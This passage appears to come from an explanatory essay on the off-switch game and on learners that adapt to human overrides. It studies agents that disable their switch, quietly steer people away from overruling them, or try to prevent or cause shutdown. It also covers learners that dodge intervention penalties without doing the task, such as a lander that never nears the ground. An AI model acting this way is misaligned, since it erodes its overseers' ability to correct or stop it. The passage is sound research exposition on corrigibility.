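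$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi_H'(U)\bigr] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi_H'$ is the slope of $\pi_H$ and $C$ is the event that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The second term is what these reversals would cost if they were random. The first outweighs it when the robot is unsure enough and the human is noticeably more likely to allow good actions than bad ones.

### Objections to relying on uncertainty

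The case for deferring weakens as the robot becomes more confident. With the same payoffs of $+4$ and $-5$, the human has to be more and more reliable:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if the human is right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 55% of the time |
| 90% | 3.10 | 88% of the time |
| 99% | 3.91 | 98.8% of the time |

This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident does the same calculation, so it stops deferring when correction matters most. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, and advises against building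 such systems on machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

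The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises the more basic doubts that an AI agent might not value learning at all, and that even one that does might not learn our actual preferences.

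Private information is a problem even when the human is perfectly rational and the robot shares her goals. Garber and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, find that the robot sometimes avoids being switched off in optimal play. A small invented case shows how. The robot sees a test result, the human sees a symptom, and the four combinations are equally likely. The action is worth:

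| | Mild symptom | Severe symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring test | 4 | 3 |
| Worrying test | 2 | −5 |

If the robot always waits, the human stops it whenever the symptom is severe, because the action is then worth $-1$ on average as far as she can tell. The average result is 1.5. If the robot acts at once after a reassuring test and waits only after a worrying one, the average rises to 2.25.

The robot could instead tell her the test result, which also achieves 2.25 and leaves the decision with her. This is a reason for an advice system to show the evidence behind its recommendations. However, Garber and colleagues also find that when communication is limited, adding to it can make the robot defer *less*, though it never lowers the expected payoff.

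*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers agents that treat their goal as settled and give an override no value as a correction. Such an agent gains from making overrides less likely, and it can do this without harming anyone or removing anyone's right to overrule it. People keep that right but never use it to any effect. Clark acknowledges disagreement about how common such agents are, but the adherence-aware learner in the five-state example fits this description because its reward is fixed and its model treats every override as chance. It advises the person to avoid State 2, where they remain free to overrule it.

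Other approaches don't rely on uncertainty. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. As Clark describes it, Thornley's proposed solution leaves the agent's preferences incomplete, so that it has no preference between some pairs of outcomes. The possibility that an agent will try to cause intervention matters for advice systems too, because a learner that earns a reward each time a person takes over has a reason to perform badly, as with the driving program in the previous section.

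A more practical reply is to protect the override from the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. It recommends building these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. This stops a robot from disabling its switch, but it wouldn't change the advice in the five-state example, where the learner never touches the controls.

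### The cost of ignoring overrides

Ignoring overrides is the simplest design to build with Q-learning, since the learner only has to log implemented actions. The main drawback is worse advice when the objective is right and the overrides are mistakes. The loss was 0.07 per run in the example, and the planning section showed that it has no upper limit in other problems.

The learner may also perform badly after an override if it doesn't know that one took place. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones steered by a program that uses a memory of recent observations. A pilot or safety system sometimes takes over to avoid a hazard. During the takeover, the memory keeps updating with observations from a flight path the program didn't choose, and the drone is more likely to collide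 with something once the program regains control.

They tested three designs that give the program information about the interruption. The best design reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%, without reducing performance in uninterrupted flights.

A learner may need to account for past overrides even if its designer doesn't want it to avoid future ones. In principle it can do the first without the second, but a program that knows about overrides and trains on total reward could learn to avoid them. A designer should test for this separately, since it could happen even if collisions fall.

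### Adapting only to known errors

A designer can also sort overrides by cause, so that the learner plans around those people would agree were mistakes, such as a forgotten dose or a missed turning, and ignores the rest. The adherence-aware update stays the same, except that the probability of a known error replaces $1-\theta$. Langlois and Everitt describe the same idea for the whisky and the off switch, where the designer treats one kind of intervention as part of the environment and the other as a modified action. They note that this works only when the intervention depends on the learner's choice in the current state, not on its whole policy.

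In the five-state example, people deviate 30% of the time. If 5 of these 30 percentage points are known slips, the learner plans for an adherence of 0.95 and recommends the route through State 2. If 25 points are known slips, it plans for 0.75 and recommends the baseline. The recommendation changes at 10 points, so it depends on how someone classifies the overrides.

Classifying the overrides is therefore the difficult part. Few organisations can ignore overrides at random, as the car-parts retailer did. Asking people afterwards is easier, but they may not admit to mistakes. The system's developers shouldn't decide alone either, because they could count every inconvenient override as an error, which would bring back the original problem. The learner should leave unexplained overrides out of its plan, although this will make its advice somewhat worse if most of them turn out to be slips.

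### Treating an override as evidence about the objective

The most ambitious design treats the reward as uncertain and lets the learner use overrides to update its estimate of what the human values. In the previous section, the learner used overrides as evidence about the patient.

Suppose the learner in the five-state example assigns a 10% probability to State 5 being worth 2 per step and a 90% probability to it being worth 0. In its model, people in State 2 choose State 5 with 90% probability if it is worth 2, and with 30% probability, out of habit, if it is worth 0. Each choice of State 5 from State 2 triples the learner's odds that State 5 is worth 2.

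| People in State 2 who chose State 5, in a row | Probability that State 5 is worth 2 | Best advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Baseline |
| 1 | 25% | Through State 2 to State 4 |
| 2 | 50% | Through State 2, then either state |
| 3 | 75% | Through State 2 to State 5 |

When someone chooses State 4 instead, the odds fall by a factor of seven, so a few lapses among many people who follow the advice won't mislead the learner.

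But the result depends on the assumed 90% and 30%. If the learner's model assumes that only 10% of people choose State 5 by mistake, its estimate of the goal will in the long run follow the more common choice. If 60% of people then choose State 5 out of bad habit, the learner will treat the trap as the goal. Overrides can correct the objective only if the learner has a realistic model of how often people are wrong.

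Penalising the learner for every override would avoid this modelling, but the learner may then avoid overrides without doing its task well. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor who stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. A learner that optimised only for avoiding interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Similarly, an advice system can avoid being overruled by recommending whatever the person was already going to do, but this wouldn't improve their decisions.

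They explain the failure by the size of the set of policies that minimise interventions, which depends on how much the interventions reveal. If the expert stops every departure from one optimal policy, the set contains only that policy, but if the expert stops only a single bad action in a single state, it includes many policies that never do the task.

Their method, RIFT, narrows the choice by starting from an existing policy $\pi_0$ that already does part of the task. It maximises

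$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from the old one, and $\omega$ sets how much that counts. The lander trained this way learned to land. RIFT also beat the method based on avoidance alone in two simulated walking and running tasks, most clearly when interventions revealed little and the starting policy was good.

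The starting policy has to contain information that the interventions don't. When Pronovost and colleagues built one from the interventions alone, it succeeded nearly half the time and RIFT barely changed that. Their experts were also simulated, so the results don't show how well the method works with people who intervene late, inconsistently or for reasons of their own. (It did cope with simulated delays and random errors.)

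No method can learn from overrides that never happen. In the example above, the learner starts out recommending the baseline, so nobody visits State 2 and the learner's 10% belief never changes. To test that belief, it has to send some people there. It estimates that recommending State 2 returns 0.472 on average instead of 0.5, so each test lowers the expected return by 0.028. That is a small loss if many later users benefit from the result, but the people sent to State 2 bear the risk of ending up in the trap, and they should know that the recommendation is a test.
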